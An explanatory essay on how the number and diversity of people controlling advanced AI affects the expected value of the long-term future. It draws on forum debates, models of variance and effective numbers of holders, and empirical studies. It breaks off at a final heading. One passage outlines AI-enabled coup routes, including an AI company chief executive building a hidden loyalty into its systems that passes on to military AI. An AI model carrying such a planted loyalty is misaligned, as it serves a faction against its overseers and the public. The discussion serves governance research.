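# How the Number and Diversity of Power Holders Affects the Expected Value of the Future

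## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Whoever controls the most advanced artificial intelligence may one day decide what happens to nearly all the resources humanity can reach, on Earth and eventually far beyond it. That could be one person or a very broad public. Researchers in AI governance and in the philosophy of the long-term future ask whether there is reason to expect a better future if many people with different values shape it than if a few people do, and if so, how much better.

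Four cases span the range from one power holder to billions. A single ruler might decide everything. One nation might dominate the rest, leaving decisions to its government (perhaps a few dozen people) or to all its citizens (perhaps a few hundred million). A coalition of states might share control through a treaty or a common institution. Or all of the roughly eight billion people alive might have about equal shares of power.

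A *power holder* is a person or group whose values determine how some part of the future's resources is used. The holder's *share* is the fraction of all resources, or of decision weight, that the holder controls. It can be property, such as a set of star systems, or a vote in a body that decides for everyone. Even in the broadest case, animals, digital minds and people not yet born have no share, so their fate depends on what the power holders care about.

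### How AI could concentrate power

Power today is very unequal but still fairly spread out. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Power is spread out partly because large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Dictators also depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

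Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company wants its Claude models to behave, describes this need for "many hands" as a natural check on illegitimate seizures of power. AI could remove that check by doing the work instead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might press for military AI that puts his or her orders above the law. The chief executive of an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into its systems, which would pass it on to the systems they design, eventually including some that control an army's robots. Or a few officials and executives might keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves. After such a coup, strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could also replace the allies who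 had helped, so a seizure of power by a faction could end as rule by one person.

Power could become more concentrated without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human participation, and that a state that relied on taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to represent its citizens. Automation would also move income from workers to the owners of capital. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, points out that capital is already far more unequal than labour. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) makes the historical argument that modern democracy grew out of an unusual set of conditions, which automation may end.

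In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, a lower figure mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. These are gut estimates fed partly through a simple model, with wide ranges. According to Hadshar, power might stay spread out because competitors keep pace with the leading developer, governments redistribute the gains from automation, or would-be usurpers hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them.

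A change of regime matters for the whole future only if it lasts. *Lock-in* is the point after which nobody can in practice change a distribution of power or values. Human dictators die, but AI systems could keep pursuing a dead ruler's aims indefinitely, and a ruler of the whole world would face no foreign enemy. A coup in one country would not be enough for lock-in by itself because, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, outside powers could still prevent the new regime from entrenching itself. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) names other occasions for lock-in, including the creation of a permanent world government and the settlement of space. Owners of star systems could trade them or give them away later, but according to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the first allocation would strongly influence the final one.

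### Putting a number on a future

Comparing the four cases requires a common scale. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* assigns a value of 0 to extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity, and 1 to the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has a value of 0.3, for example, if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future full of misery can have a value below 0. A *near-best future* achieves most of the value physically attainable, and Forethought sets the threshold at 0.9.

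A future that would look wonderful to anyone alive today may still score only 0.1 on this scale. Some moral views do not fit on the scale because they treat certain outcomes as neither better than, worse than, nor equal to one another. Views on which people have duties other than producing the best outcome can fit if they rank outcomes consistently.

The ranking also depends on a moral view. Two people can agree on every fact about a future, but one may score it 0.9 and the other 0.001. Forethought's essay on diversity uses the moral system its writer would endorse on reflection, and leaves much of that system open. This uncertainty makes the question hard. If everyone knew the right values, and knew who held them and would keep them, giving that person control would be an easy way to get a near-best future.

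Nobody knows which future an arrangement of power would lead to. The *expected value* of an arrangement is the average value of the futures it could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Forethought observes that a permanent dictator could produce anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending mostly on what the dictator wanted. As an invented example, suppose a sole ruler has a one-in-ten chance of producing a future worth 0.9 and otherwise produces one worth 0.05. The expected value is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. A broad public certain to reach 0.2 would have a higher expected value, even though it had no chance of a near-best future.

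A dictatorship that scored well on this measure could still be wrong. Extreme concentration of power is unfair, and many of the routes to it, coups above all, are illegitimate. Anthropic judges legitimacy by whether someone gained power through a process that people widely recognise as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether its holder acts openly. A ruler could fail every one of these tests and go on to use the resources well. Fairness and legitimacy are therefore further reasons to oppose concentrated power, and the question of expected value leaves them aside. (The separation is not perfectly clean. Someone who thinks that justice is part of what makes a future good will already have counted some of it in the score.)

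### Linear and diminishing values

People differ in what they want from the future and in how much they value getting more of it once they have some. On *linear values*, twice the resources, used the same way, are twice as good. Forethought estimates that civilisation could eventually affect 20 billion galaxies. If the best future fills them all with flourishing lives, then on linear values a future that fills 10 billion is worth 0.5 and one that fills 1 billion is worth 0.05. A superb society that never left the Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth, assuming the other galaxies were put to no good use.

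Under *diminishing values*, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Someone with such values might value one flourishing galaxy at 0.9 out of a possible 1, two at 0.99 and three at 0.999. After about ten galaxies, the remaining billions would add almost nothing.

If both people are offered a choice between a tenth of all galaxies for certain and a one-in-ten chance of all of them, the person with linear values is indifferent, since each option is worth 0.1. The person with diminishing values takes the certain tenth, which is worth very nearly 1, over a gamble worth 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to the moral view used to measure the future's value. If the correct values are diminishing, people who hold them could achieve most of what is attainable with a modest share of resources, and spreading power widely makes it more likely that such people get a share. If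 the correct values are linear, a modest share achieves only a modest fraction of what is attainable, and a near-best future needs nearly all resources to go to the best uses. Forethought assumes linear values in its models but thinks that diminishing ones would probably strengthen the case for diversity.

However, the other shares must do no harm, because a view that is easy to satisfy with good things can be extremely hard to satisfy if some things are bad. Suppose one star system of happy people gets more than halfway to the greatest possible good, and bad things are treated the same way but added up separately. One star system of misery then gets more than halfway to the greatest possible bad. Forethought calculates that, on such a view, a civilisation spread over 10<sup>22</sup> stars would fall short of half the attainable value if a single one of them went badly wrong.

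Values with diminishing returns can also be roughly linear in practice. This could happen if value levels off with the total amount of good in the universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity would then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is close to straight over a short enough stretch.

Power holders may have values of both kinds. Forethought discusses a utility function U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what people spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral goods. The function f flattens out as x grows, while g is roughly linear. Beyond some level of wealth, each extra unit adds more utility when spent on moral goods, so even someone with a weak moral preference ends up devoting almost everything to them. Sufficiently rich rulers may still not do good, because a roughly linear preference need not be for anything good. A ruler might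 want endless temples to a favoured god, or as many galaxies as possible.

How much power holders compete depends on whether their values are *resource-compatible*, meaning that the same pool of resources can almost fully satisfy both. Someone who wants a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way barely competes with someone who cares about distant galaxies. But two people compete over every galaxy if one wants them all full of life and the other wants them all left pristine. Compatibility affects how much holders can gain from *moral trade*, an exchange that each party accepts because it makes the world better by its own values.

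### Holders, independent powers and moral diversity

Discussions of concentrated power often treat the number of people who hold power as though it were also the number of actors who can fight each other. An *independent power* is an actor able to act or fight without anyone's permission. The two numbers can come apart completely:

| | One independent power | Several or many independent powers |
|---|---|---|
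| **One or a few power holders** | A world dictator | Rival dictators, each with an army |
| **Many power holders** | A world government answerable to its voters | Millions of sovereign enclaves |

A world government with a billion voters is one independent power with a billion power holders. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. Both arrangements in the left-hand column are singletons by that definition, whether or not the government answers to its people. Either would stop being a singleton if independent space colonies grew up within reach of Earth.

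Some of the four cases could fit in more than one place in the table. A coalition of states counts as one independent power if it pools its forces and as several if its members keep their own armies. Equal shares for all living people could mean equal votes or equal territories. The difference matters because the likely benefits of including more people come mostly from giving their values a share, while the danger of war comes from actors that nobody can restrain. For example, adding voters to a government brings in new values without creating another army.

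*Moral diversity* is how much the power holders' values differ from one another. It can be high or low in any arrangement with more than one holder. Twenty-five colleagues who seized power together from inside an AI company would probably have more similar backgrounds and outlooks than twenty-five people drawn at random from the whole world. Forethought estimates that between 10,000 and a million power holders would be best, but its models assume that any two holders differ as much as two randomly selected living people. It considers that assumption least safe for small groups, where the people who take power are likely to know each other already.

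## Why drawing on few people raises variance and when that lowers expected value

A small group of rulers is a small sample of humanity, and small samples vary more than large ones. In a simple model, a fraction p of everyone alive has good values and would use any share of the future well, while the rest would use theirs for something worthless but harmless. N randomly chosen people hold power and get equal shares of resources. The *good share* is the fraction of resources that goes to people with good values.

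Each holder has a probability p of being good, so the expected good share is p whether the number of holders, N, is one or eight billion. N changes only the spread around that average. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected value, is p(1 − p)/N. If p = 0.1, a sole holder makes the good share 100% with probability 10%, and zero otherwise. Ten holders include nobody good 35% of the time, and three or more good people 7% of the time. With a million holders, the good share is almost always between 9.9% and 10.1%.

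If the value of a future equals its good share, expected value is 0.1 for any number of holders. The number matters only when value is a curved function of the good share. Suppose value is the square root of the good share, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. A guaranteed good share of 0.1 is then worth 0.32. An even chance of 0 or 0.2 has the same average share but is worth only 0.22 on average, because rising from 0.1 to 0.2 adds less value than falling from 0.1 to 0 removes. By Jensen's inequality, spread lowers expected value when the curve flattens and raises it when the curve steepens.

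The table gives expected values for p = 0.1. In the last column, a future is worth 1 if the good share is at least half and 0 otherwise.

| Power holders | Variance of the good share | Value equals the good share | Value is its square root | Value needs a good share of a half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
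| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.10 | 0.31 | almost 0 |
| Very many | almost 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | almost 0 |

With the square root, ten holders already get about two-thirds of the possible gain. That depends on p, however. If only one person in 10,000 has good values, expected value is 0.0001 for one ruler, about 0.0003 for ten and 0.01 for a very large group, and most of the gain arrives only once there are thousands of holders. In the last column concentration wins, since a large group with 10% good people never gets near a half. (Two rulers are an oddity. They score 0.19, because one good ruler out of two already holds half.)

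### Where the argument comes from

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists concentrated power among the obstacles to a mostly-great future, meaning one worth more than 0.5, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral views, so there may be nobody to bargain for those views. MacAskill and Moorhouse summarised the essay for an online forum in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), where a commenter called Oscar replied that the conclusion was right but possibly for the wrong reason. A small group is more likely to contain nobody with the correct view, but it is also more likely to contain an unusually high fraction of people who hold it. Oscar wrote that concentration by itself therefore only increases the variance, which is bad in expectation if having 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as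 good as having 1%. MacAskill answered that this was the argument they had meant to make.

The case against small groups therefore depends on what makes the curve flatten. Values with diminishing returns would flatten it, and so would trade, because people with a small share can often buy what they care about most from others who care about it less. But Forethought doubts that trade achieves much between groups whose values are all linear and who care as much about the distant future as the near. If the correct values and the competing ones are all linear, the curve is close to a straight line, and on this argument a ruler picked at random from humanity would have about the same expected value as humanity as a whole.

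Economists reached the same result much earlier. Sah's *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991) compared a society to a fortune divided among investment managers who differ in ability. If the managers are chosen at random and work independently, having fewer of them leaves average future wealth unchanged but increases volatility. A centralised society may get a leader like Lee Kuan Yew or one like Idi Amin. Sah also considered organisations in which each additional good manager adds less output than the one before. In these organisations, the wider spread under centralisation lowers expected output.

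Some evidence supports the claim that drawing on few people raises variance. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates vary more in centralised societies, both between countries and within one country over time. The fastest-growing and slowest-growing countries were both more likely to be autocracies. However, growth over a few decades is very different from the use of galaxies, and autocrats are not a random sample of the people they rule. The finding also doesn't show whether higher variance lowers expected value, which depends on the shape of the curve.

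### When concentration comes out ahead

Sah's analysis of managers and the two-kinds model both make the convenient assumption that bad people are useless rather than harmful. Replying to Oscar on this point, Fin Moorhouse wrote that views on which extra good adds less and less value tend to be more sensitive to bad things, and that the expected amount of bad might grow with the number of actors much as the amount of good does.

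In an invented example, a very large group can have a lower expected value than a sole ruler. Suppose 10% of people have good values, 2% want to create terrible things, and the rest do neither. The value of a future is the square root of the share of power holders with good values, minus three times the square root of the share who want to create terrible things. A sole ruler chosen at random then has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04. For a very large group, the figure is 0.316 − 0.424 = −0.108, which is worse than extinction. The large group almost certainly includes a few people of both kinds, and under these assumptions the bad they produce outweighs the good.

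Weighting the bad heavily would not by itself reverse the result. If the bad counted as three times its share, with no square root, expected harm would be 0.06 for any number of holders, and the large group would score 0.256. Moorhouse's reply depends on a view on which the first small amount of harm does much of the damage. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* examines some such views, including one on which a single bad star system spoils a whole civilisation.

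Decision rules can have a similar effect. Forethought notes that under majority rule, the majority could ban things that a minority values highly. If 10% of a large electorate has good values and a single vote settles everything, that minority loses every time, whereas a dictator picked by lottery would have good values 10% of the time (see the last column of the table). This is an argument against winner-takes-all voting more than against broad power, because the same 10% would control a tenth of the future if the electorate divided resources instead. When good values are common, majority rule does better than the lottery. With p = 0.6, a sole ruler is good 60% of the time, while 101 random voters contain a good majority about 98% of the time.

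The effect of a threshold depends on whether it lies above or below the average. If a future needed only a 5% share of good rulers to go well, one ruler would score 0.1, ten would score 0.65, and a very large group would score nearly 1. Sah describes a low threshold of this kind. An economy whose capital falls below a certain level may not recover for a long time, and one bad dictator can push it there within a few periods. Under those conditions, a centralised society falls further behind over time, even if central decision-making has economies of scale.

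Dividing up decisions can also hurt. Forethought suggests that the value of a future may work like a product of several factors, so that doing badly on any one of them loses most of the value. Suppose two issues matter, only people with good values get them right, and each person independently has a 10% chance of having good values. A ruler who decides both issues gets both right 10% of the time. If a different person decides each issue, both come out right only 1% of the time. With ten issues and ten people, the probability that all come out right is one in ten billion.

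How much weight these cases deserve depends more on institutions than on ethics. Forethought considers it very implausible that value itself grows faster than the resources devoted to it. A steepening curve must therefore come from something else, such as a voting rule, a division of authority, or one holder's ability to spoil what the others build. People designing a broad distribution of power could change some of these.

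### Similar holders count as fewer

The formula p(1 − p)/N assumes that knowing one holder's values tells you nothing about another's. The correlation r measures how far that is from true. It is 0 for independent holders and 1 for holders who always match. With correlation, every pair of holders adds something to the variance, which becomes p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent holders gives the *effective number*:

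N<sub>eff</sub> = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Odds Law* (2026) calculates that a committee of a thousand members counts as only about ten independent members when the correlation between them, r, is 0.1. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many members join.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula, credited there to the statistician Leslie Kish, to a panel of nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and Kohli checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the last four added only 0.22 of a judge in total. The models came from American, Chinese and French companies, but that variety did little to make their errors independent. Errors on a language task are not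 evidence about rulers' values, but power holders who took moral advice from AI systems as alike as these might also become more alike.

The correlation r is likely to be highest when a close-knit group seizes power. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models voters who follow an opinion leader with some probability π and otherwise make up their own minds. If the leader comes from the same population as the followers, the correlation between two followers is π². Suppose 25 colleagues carry out a coup and each has a 70% chance of adopting the leader's values. Then r is 0.49, and the 25 count as about two independent people. With p = 0.1 and the square-root curve, the expected value is about 0.20, compared with 0.29 for 25 strangers and 0.10 for the leader alone.

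Two independent holders would score only 0.14, though, so the effective number makes the group look worse than it is. The formula matches only variance, a limit that *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) demonstrates for majority votes. It considers a group that copies a single member with probability r and otherwise acts independently. With a thousand holders and r = 0.1, the effective number is about ten. On the square-root curve, this group's expected value is 0.29, while ten independent holders would get 0.25. If value requires a good share of at least half, the group gets 0.01 and the ten independent holders get 0.002, since copying is the only realistic way for such a large group to reach half. Similarity raises or lowers expected value in the same cases as spread does, but the size of the effect depends on how the similarity arises.

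For a whole nation, r may be quite low. *Personality traits across countries* compared 30 traits in about 130,000 people and found that country explained 1.8% of the variation on average. If we take that as the correlation between compatriots, even a very large nation counts as at most 56 independent people, but on the square-root curve this lowers expected value only from 0.32 to 0.31. Personality is an imperfect guide to morals, and the one trait on which countries differed substantially, liberalism, is closer to moral outlook than most of the others. Still, *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) studied values directly in three large sets of surveys and also found more agreement than disagreement between countries.

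Even a random draw from all of humanity leaves one source of correlation, because nobody knows p. Suppose it is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. Every holder is then more likely to be good if p is 15%, which amounts to a correlation of about 0.03 and caps the effective number of holders at 36. The loss is again small on the square-root curve, where the expected value for a very large group falls from 0.316 to 0.305. It would be much larger if p might be zero, since adding people cannot help if none of them has good values.

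### Random draw, equal shares, fixed values

If power holders are not drawn at random, the average good share can depend on N. People who gain sole power may be better or worse than a random person, and Oscar's comment mentions the worry that power-seekers tend to be worse. In the model, with p = 0.1 and a straight line, a sole ruler gives a higher expected value than a very large group if the ruler's chance of having good values exceeds 10%. With the square-root curve, that chance would have to exceed 32%. Defenders of centralisation have long hoped to find good enough rulers by choosing a few people very carefully, but Sah doubts that any selection procedure can foresee which qualities a society will need.

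Unequal shares of power do not change the average if the size of a share is unrelated to its holder's values, but they raise the variance because the largest holders dominate the result. If one holder has half of all power and a thousand others split the rest equally, the variance is about what four equal holders would produce, so a headcount of 1,001 badly overstates how widely power is spread. If the big shares go mostly to people with worse values, the average also falls.

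Values may also change after people gain power. A sole ruler surrounded by flatterers may get worse, and a group whose members argue with each other may get better. The average quality of holders' values would then depend on N, so the number of holders would affect expected value even if the future's value rose linearly with the share of power held by people with good values. Persuasion also makes holders more alike. Suppose a million holders debate until they all agree, and good arguments win no more often than bad ones. The group then ends up with good values about 10% of the time, the same as a single ruler picked at random. It would do better only if good arguments had some advantage in the debate or enough members kept their own view.

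The model also assumes that the number of holders does not directly affect what they can do with their resources. Sah notes that central control may bring economies of scale, and that coordinating many people causes delays and misunderstandings. Moorhouse, however, tentatively suggested that a larger group offers more trading partners, so even someone with linear values might achieve more in it.

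## How much people's values differ and who ends up as sole ruler

The two-kinds model doesn't specify how many people have good values or how bad the rest are. Both matter most under a sole ruler, because nobody else's values can make up for the ruler's.

A ruler with advanced AI might live for a very long time, learn almost anything and have a change of heart, so the ruler's present opinions are an imperfect guide to what they would later want. The debate is therefore often about *extrapolated values*, meaning what a person would want after learning more and reflecting longer. These are also called "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV, a term first used for humanity as a whole. In 2026, writers on the forum LessWrong argued over whether even a notorious autocrat's extrapolated values would lead to a good future.

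### Would almost anyone do?

Habryka's *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) considers a ruler many readers would expect to be among the worst. The essay imagines that Putin has everything he wants, faces no threat to his position and can make himself wiser. Habryka's best guess is that Putin would then fill the universe with flourishing beings who are happy in recognisably human ways. The essay compares this future with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. Habryka would still prefer a future based on his own values, and does not claim that all minds converge as they grow wiser.

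Habryka argues that rulers do terrible things mostly to stay in power. An autocrat depends on a small circle of supporters, so he has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever he would personally like. On this view, a ruler in no danger of losing power would lose most of his reasons for cruelty, and would still have friends, people he loves and a fairly normal sense of beauty. Habryka adds that nations habitually exaggerate how evil their enemies' leaders are.

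Suffering might still arise as a by-product, as it does on factory farms. Habryka thinks this unlikely because a process perfected for one purpose would lose whatever that purpose didn't need. For example, the ideal source of beef would be a mass of growing muscle and fat that feels nothing. If suffering did make some process more efficient, even slight concern about it would lead a ruler to choose a different one.

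Revenge is harder to dismiss, but Habryka doubts that it grows with the resources available. A ruler might torture thousands of enemies forever, which would be appalling but small compared with the good of a flourishing cosmos. To outweigh that good, the ruler would have to create vast numbers of new victims. Habryka expects only a fanatic to want that, and thinks someone with such a damaged mind would struggle to win and hold high office. In the comments, Habryka was more than 90% confident that things would turn out fine under Putin, and put the chance that Putin wants torture for its own sake at about 3%.

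Thane Ruthenis replied that plenty of people enjoy having power over others, including the power to terrify them. Putin might therefore choose to be a tyrant even if he didn't need to, because he wanted his victims to suffer. Ruthenis thought Putin controlling advanced AI would be worse than extinction in expectation. Habryka answered that a wish for people to terrorise probably wouldn't scale up, and that minds designed for the role might not really suffer. Another commenter saw no reason for a taste for cruelty to scale differently from other tastes. Just as art lovers want future people to invent new kinds of art, someone who loved cruelty might want endless new kinds of cruelty. Habryka agreed that such a person would be a much harder case, but his view depended on such people being extremely rare.

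Some people may also want punishment for its own sake. Ruthenis gave the example of a religious zealot whose idea of a just world includes people burning in hell. Habryka expects almost anyone who reflects to give up false beliefs with such large consequences. Losing those beliefs would change the mind of a zealot who wants hell only because they believe God commands it, but one who has come to see hell as part of justice could stop believing in God and still want it.

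A ruler could waste the future without being a zealot or a sadist. Ruthenis described a selfish ruler who stores most resources to prolong his own life and keeps a small court, where everyone lives and dies at his whim. The terror would then be on about the same scale as the flourishing. Habryka replied that nearly everyone wants children, and wants those children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos. Ruthenis's objection has force even if the court is happy, because on linear values such a small paradise is worth practically nothing.

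Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that Putin would reflect at all. People dislike changing their minds, and a ruler could ignore an AI whose advice implied that he was a bad person. Habryka found it hard to imagine this lasting for centuries, since staying the same for so long would take deliberate effort. But a ruler could become far more intelligent without reconsidering his values, and might lock them in because doing so is best by the standard of those values. Habryka also conceded that most of the ways Putin might end up in charge would go "much dumber" than the one in the essay. The 90% therefore applies to a ruler who has trustworthy AI and uses it well, and the figure for a ruler in general must be lower.

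### How common are lasting cruelty and folly?

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (May 2026), a reply on the same forum, challenges the assumption that cruelty is rare. The writer agrees that Putin would probably not have lastingly cruel values if only a few people did. But the writer guesses that between 5% and 50% of people are "CEV-monsters", who would keep hurting others for no strategic reason even when they felt perfectly secure. At that rate, Putin could be one without being exceptional.

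The reply adds a group it calls "CEV-insane", people who would destroy things they themselves value. One might believe that death gives life meaning and make everyone mortal and of average intelligence. Another might conclude that life is suffering and end it, and a third might botch an attempt to modify their own mind. None of them need to wish anyone harm, so evidence that most people are kind does little to rule them out.

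Commenters offered much lower figures for cruelty, partly because they were counting something narrower. One guessed that fewer than 5% of people would want large-scale suffering after reflection, and thought a ruler who took revenge on particular enemies but was otherwise nice would be much less bad. Another guessed that around 1% of people have more sadism than empathy.

How much the difference matters depends on how bad a cruel ruler's future would be. Suppose, for illustration, that any ruler who isn't cruel produces a future worth 0.2. The table shows how negative the value of a cruel ruler's future must be for extinction to have the higher expected value.

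| Chance that the ruler is cruel | Value of a cruel ruler's future at which the overall expected value is zero |
|---|---|
| 1% | −19.8 |
| 3% | −6.5 |
| 10% | −1.8 |
| 50% | −0.2 |

Someone who thinks the worst future is about as bad as the best future is good would accept the gamble in the first three rows. Someone who gives suffering ten times that weight would accept it only in the first row. So two people can agree that Putin has a 3% chance of being cruel and still disagree about whether his rule would be better than extinction. One of Habryka's critics would rather have no future than a new paradise in which a single person suffers the longest torture physically possible, so that critic would find almost any risk too high.

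Psychologists have measured related traits in the general population. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) pooled earlier studies and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopathic, or 1.2% by the standard clinical checklist. But psychopathy is mainly callousness, and a callous ruler is more likely to resemble Ruthenis's selfish ruler than a torturer. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013), 71 people chose among unpleasant jobs such as cleaning toilets, and just over a quarter chose to drop live bugs into what they believed was a killing machine. A mild taste for cruelty may therefore be fairly common, though a choice about insects in a laboratory is very weak evidence of what someone would do with galaxies after centuries of thought.

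The same person might also end up with very different values depending on the order in which they change. In the reply's example, Hitler gains godlike knowledge and self-control. If the knowledge comes first, he learns that Jews did not cause the problems he blamed on them, and he stops being antisemitic. If the self-control comes first, he worries that his values might drift and makes his Nazi ideals permanent before he can learn better. One commenter objected that nobody benefits from turning a mistaken means into a permanent end. But Hitler would not know that it was mistaken, and religious people might make a similar change to avoid losing their faith. Another commenter pointed out that the original CEV proposal is based on what is common to every path a person's reflection might take, whereas a real ruler takes only one path.

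Path dependence in how people's values develop adds a second source of variation in outcomes. Under a single ruler, the outcome depends on who that person is and on how their values happen to develop. If many power holders reflect separately, lucky and unlucky developments partly cancel out, as good and bad starting values do.

### Kind rulers with different aims

Habryka mainly asks whether a ruler would do better than nothing, but a future can be better than nothing and still lose nearly everything of value. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill said he would expect "radical divergence" between people if right and wrong depended only on what each person would want after ideal reflection. His reason was that small and arbitrary facts about each person's psychology would decide where reflection led. Many people who hold this view of right and wrong instead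 expect humans to end up agreeing.

He illustrated this with two people who agree on almost everything. Both think only conscious experience matters and add up happiness in the same way, but they differ slightly over how good particular experiences are. With limited technology, they would support the same policies, such as better health care. If they could design any kind of mind, each would look for the experience with the most value per unit of resources and make as much of it as possible. Their small disagreement could lead them to pick completely different experiences, and each might see the other's universe as mostly wasted.

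Habryka allows that humans may diverge radically too, so the two positions are compatible. Nearly everyone might produce a future above 0 but far short of 1. How the scores are distributed depends on which values are correct. If the correct values are linear and demanding, most people would score close to 0 and a rare few close to 1, as in the two-kinds model with a small p. If they are diminishing and easy to satisfy, most people would do well, and most of the variation would come from the minority whose futures are terrible.

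### Does secure power make people better?

In August 2026 Seth Herd and a forum writer called cousin_it debated whether one or a few people should control a powerful, obedient AI. Herd set out his side at length in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He argues that power has corrupted people throughout history because holding it was dangerous. Most monarchs who lost power risked death or torture for themselves and their families. A ruler whose AI removed every threat would not face that danger, and Herd claims that such "secure power probably purifies".

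He reasons that nearly everyone feels more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that circumstances shape behaviour and character more than people usually assume. Secure rulers would therefore behave better at once and, over decades or centuries, become better people. They would give up almost nothing by being generous, so even weak concern for others would be enough to make everyone rich. Herd calls the psychological evidence for all this indirect.

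Herd thinks greed, ignorance and incompetence have caused most of the suffering under dictators. Russian nobles exploited their serfs mainly for labour and income, and some of the worst abuses seem to have come when a noble faced ruin. Herd's knowledge of this period comes from asking AI models about it. He estimates that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. In one Soviet case, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and met the target by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled output for years. An AI that could do all the work and give honest advice would remove most of these causes.

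Herd predicts a good to very good outcome with 90% to 99% probability, and a truly horrible one with 1% to 10%. He judges outcomes largely by whether the people living in them, and thoughtful people today, would approve, which is a much lower bar than a near-best future. He expects most rulers to end up wanting freedom and welfare for others while reserving a great deal for pet projects, and he accepts that this might be a moral tragedy compared with the best possible future. Making eight billion people rich takes a tiny part of one galaxy. If value grows in proportion to the resources used, the value of the future depends on what the ruler does with the remaining resources.

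cousin_it drew the opposite lesson from history, that rulers abuse people most where the gap in power is widest. Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. Herd can answer that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligence could get without forcing anyone to work. cousin_it's other points don't depend on greed. A ruler who needs nothing from existing people might prefer to create new favourites, and one with a strong ideology could impose it on everybody.

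A commenter on Herd's essay raised a related objection. The commenter argued that even if powerful people hurt others for profit or pleasure, and seldom for the sake of hurting them, this does not show that they are good, because good people refuse even when tempted. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive. That addresses profit better than pleasure, because a ruler could still want things that only other people can provide, such as submission.

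Much also depends on whether the ruler hears the truth. Herd argues that a superintelligence would flatter only on request, and that a ruler would remember having asked. cousin_it thinks rulers have always wanted yes-men and would choose an AI that flatters them too. Herd concedes in footnotes that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this will lead leaders to ask their AI for flattery. Another reader doubted that comfort leads to moral growth, since growth often comes from hardship and someone with unlimited entertainment may never seek it. If some rulers seek criticism and others shut it out, secure power could make rulers differ more even if it improves them on average.

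No ruler in history has had the kind of security Herd describes. The nearest cases may be hereditary rulers who faced little pressure. A commenter on the May reply looked informally at some of them and judged that about half had ruled fairly well, while nobles had controlled the rest. A second commenter distrusted that pattern, because stories about a good king with bad advisers suit everyone who is afraid to blame the king.

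Better evidence exists on how much difference a single leader makes. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, so the timing of the change was unrelated to the economy. A leader one standard deviation better than average raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strongest in autocracies, which fits Almeida and Ferreira's finding that growth varies more under centralised rule. But growth depends on leaders' competence as well as their aims, and AI could make leaders much more equal in competence. The study shows that unconstrained individuals can change a country's course, but it doesn't measure how much their values differ.

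Violence also varies with the type of regime. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder began during 35 of them, and was about three and a half times as likely under autocracies as under democracies. All of these killings took place amid struggles for control, which Herd expects secure power to end, so they are better evidence about the years when a ruler is taking over than about the millennia afterwards.

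Even if Herd is right about security, his argument doesn't favour a single power holder. His ruler is safe because no rival could attack, and a world government with a billion voters would have no rivals either. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because averaging its members' wishes would remove most of the risk from an exceptionally bad member. He thinks a group guided by the public's preferences would be much better still. He prefers few power holders to many because he fears that widely available AI would let someone build devastating weapons.

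### Who reaches the top

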